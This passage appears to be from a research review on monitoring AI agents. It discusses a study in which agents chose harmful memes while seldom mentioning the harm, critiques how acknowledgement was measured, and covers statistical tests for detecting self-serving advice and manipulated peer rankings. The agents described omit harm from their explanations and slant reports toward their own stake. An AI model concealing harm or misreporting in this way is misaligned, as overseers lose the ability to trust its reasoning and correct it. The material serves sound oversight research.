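A model that often makes harmful choices but rarely mentions the harm would be especially hard to monitor through its reasoning. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *MemeEconomy*. Their agents chose internet memes to post to online communities and earned points, called karma, for popularity. Each round included at least one meme the researchers had classed as harmful, for example because it mocked a disability or presented an invented claim as fact. The researchers warned the agents in the prompt that edgy or offensive memes had a 30% chance of removal, with a penalty.

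Ten models competed for karma in a tournament with a public leaderboard. Mistral Large chose the harmful meme in 50.0% of rounds but acknowledged a concern in only 18.3% of those choices. Gemma3-27B chose it in 91.7% of rounds and acknowledged a concern in 95.3% of those. An observer who relied on the text would have missed most of Mistral Large's harmful choices, whereas Gemma3-27B's choices alone would have been enough to alert the observer.

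How much we can learn from this about concealment depends on what the researchers counted as acknowledgement. Before choosing, each agent summarised the news event, the audience's reaction and the available memes in the "Belief" section of a form. A program searched this section for words from a fixed list, such as "risk", "dark", "violence" and "ban".

The program counted a section as acknowledging harm if it contained any word on a list, even as part of a longer word. A news summary that mentioned a travel ban would therefore count, as would the word "husband", which contains "ban". An agent that called a meme racist or cruel without using a listed word would not count. Three language-model judges assessed 130 of these sections, and the program agreed only moderately with their majority verdict (a kappa of 0.49).

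The program ignored the other sections of the form, where agents justified the risks they were taking. One of these had a field for whether the agent acknowledged the risk, and agents ticked it more often under pressure. Sakib and colleagues interpret this as willingness to accept risk, but it also means that an agent with no match in the Belief section may have mentioned the danger elsewhere.

The definition of harm is also broad. The researchers manually reviewed 380 choices they had classed as harmful and judged 228 of the memes to be merely edgy. Failing to express concern about an edgy joke is less worrying than ignoring a slur.

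The researchers argue that agents suppress what they know. Outside the game, they showed models 92 of the harmful memes and asked whether each was harmful, and the models said yes to 81. When agents chose the same memes under pressure in the game, the program found an acknowledgement in only 49 cases. Some of this gap would probably appear without any suppression, because the first figure comes from a direct question and the second from words that agents happened to use.

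A better comparison used the same measure for three models when they played for themselves and when they advised a client. When they advised a client, acknowledgement rose by an average of 12.6 percentage points and harmful choices by 9.1 points. This suggests that an agent's own stake may change what it reports more than what it chooses. Each model faced only 33 events, so the averages are based on a few dozen harmful choices.

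Even with an accurate measure of acknowledgement, an observer can't use a worried remark as evidence without knowing how often agents make such remarks before a harmless choice. The harm in this game fell on the public, and choosing a harmful meme usually meant giving up karma, since the best harmful meme was worth only about half as much on average as the best harmless one. The study shows that an agent's explanation can leave out the harm in its choice, but it does not show that an agent hides a profitable move against a rival.

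### What statistical screening can do

Needing many observations to detect quiet self-interest is a problem only where observations are scarce. An open market records every price and sale, and a platform can log all the advice that passes through it. In the Energy Society, each agent advises four rivals a day. One agent would take 94 days to send 376 messages, but the five agents together would send 600 in a 30-day run if they all stayed active.

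An observer can also screen agents without knowing the honest error rate by checking whom their mistakes favour. An honest adviser's mistakes might help itself in 10% of messages and its rival in another 10%. If a self-serving adviser still errs in its rival's favour in 10% of messages but slants 15% towards itself, 60% of its errors favour it. Telling 60% from an even split takes about 229 errors, or roughly 915 messages, compared with 376 messages when the honest rate is known. The method assumes that honest mistakes favour both sides equally, which may be untrue if agents understand their own jobs better than their rivals'.

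In *Catch Me if I Can*, Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020) use a similar idea to detect strategic reviewing when people rank their competitors' work. For each reviewer, their test calculates how the ranking they gave changed the final position of their own work, compared with a random ranking. It adds up these effects for all reviewers, then repeats the calculation many times with the authorship shuffled, so that each reviewer is paired with another work they didn't review.

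If reviewers ignore their own submissions when judging others, the real pairing should look like the shuffled ones. The test raises an alarm when the real total favours the reviewers more than about 95% of the shuffled totals do. It provably raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time if reviewers receive work at random and their honest errors are unrelated to their own submissions. A reviewer that sincerely prefers its own approach could violate the second condition, though the test tolerates some violations.

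To measure how often the test detects real manipulation, the researchers had 55 students play a ranking game and told them to improve their own position. In the first four rounds, the students knew they were playing against programs that ranked honestly. In the fifth, they played against each other. The researchers repeatedly drew groups of 20 students and tested their rankings, with and without a set of impartial rankings for comparison.

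| Round | Detection rate with impartial rankings | Detection rate without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 17% |
| 2 | 57% | 2% |
| 3 | 87% | 16% |
| 4 | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | 9% | 8% |

Detection improved as the students learned to manipulate effectively. The test is designed to detect manipulation that works, but in the first round half of the students reversed the true order, which gains nothing on average. Stelmakh and colleagues attribute the poor result in round 5 to that round's particular assignment of work to reviewers.

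The right-hand column shows how much harder manipulation is to detect without honest rankings for comparison. The students had chosen rankings that would help them against honest rivals. Without impartial rankings, the test could judge those choices only against the rankings of other manipulators, where the same strategy often gives no advantage. The same problem could arise on a platform whose agents all run on one model if they all manipulate.

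The remedy may take fairly little effort, because the impartial rankings don't need a separate set of reviewers. For homework, for instance, the teacher's ranking is enough. On an agent platform, the rankings could come from people or from models with nothing at stake in the contest.

A positive result applies to the reviewers as a group and doesn't identify which of them manipulated their rankings. It would give an organiser good reason to bring in outside reviewers or change the scoring rules, but no grounds for penalising a particular agent.
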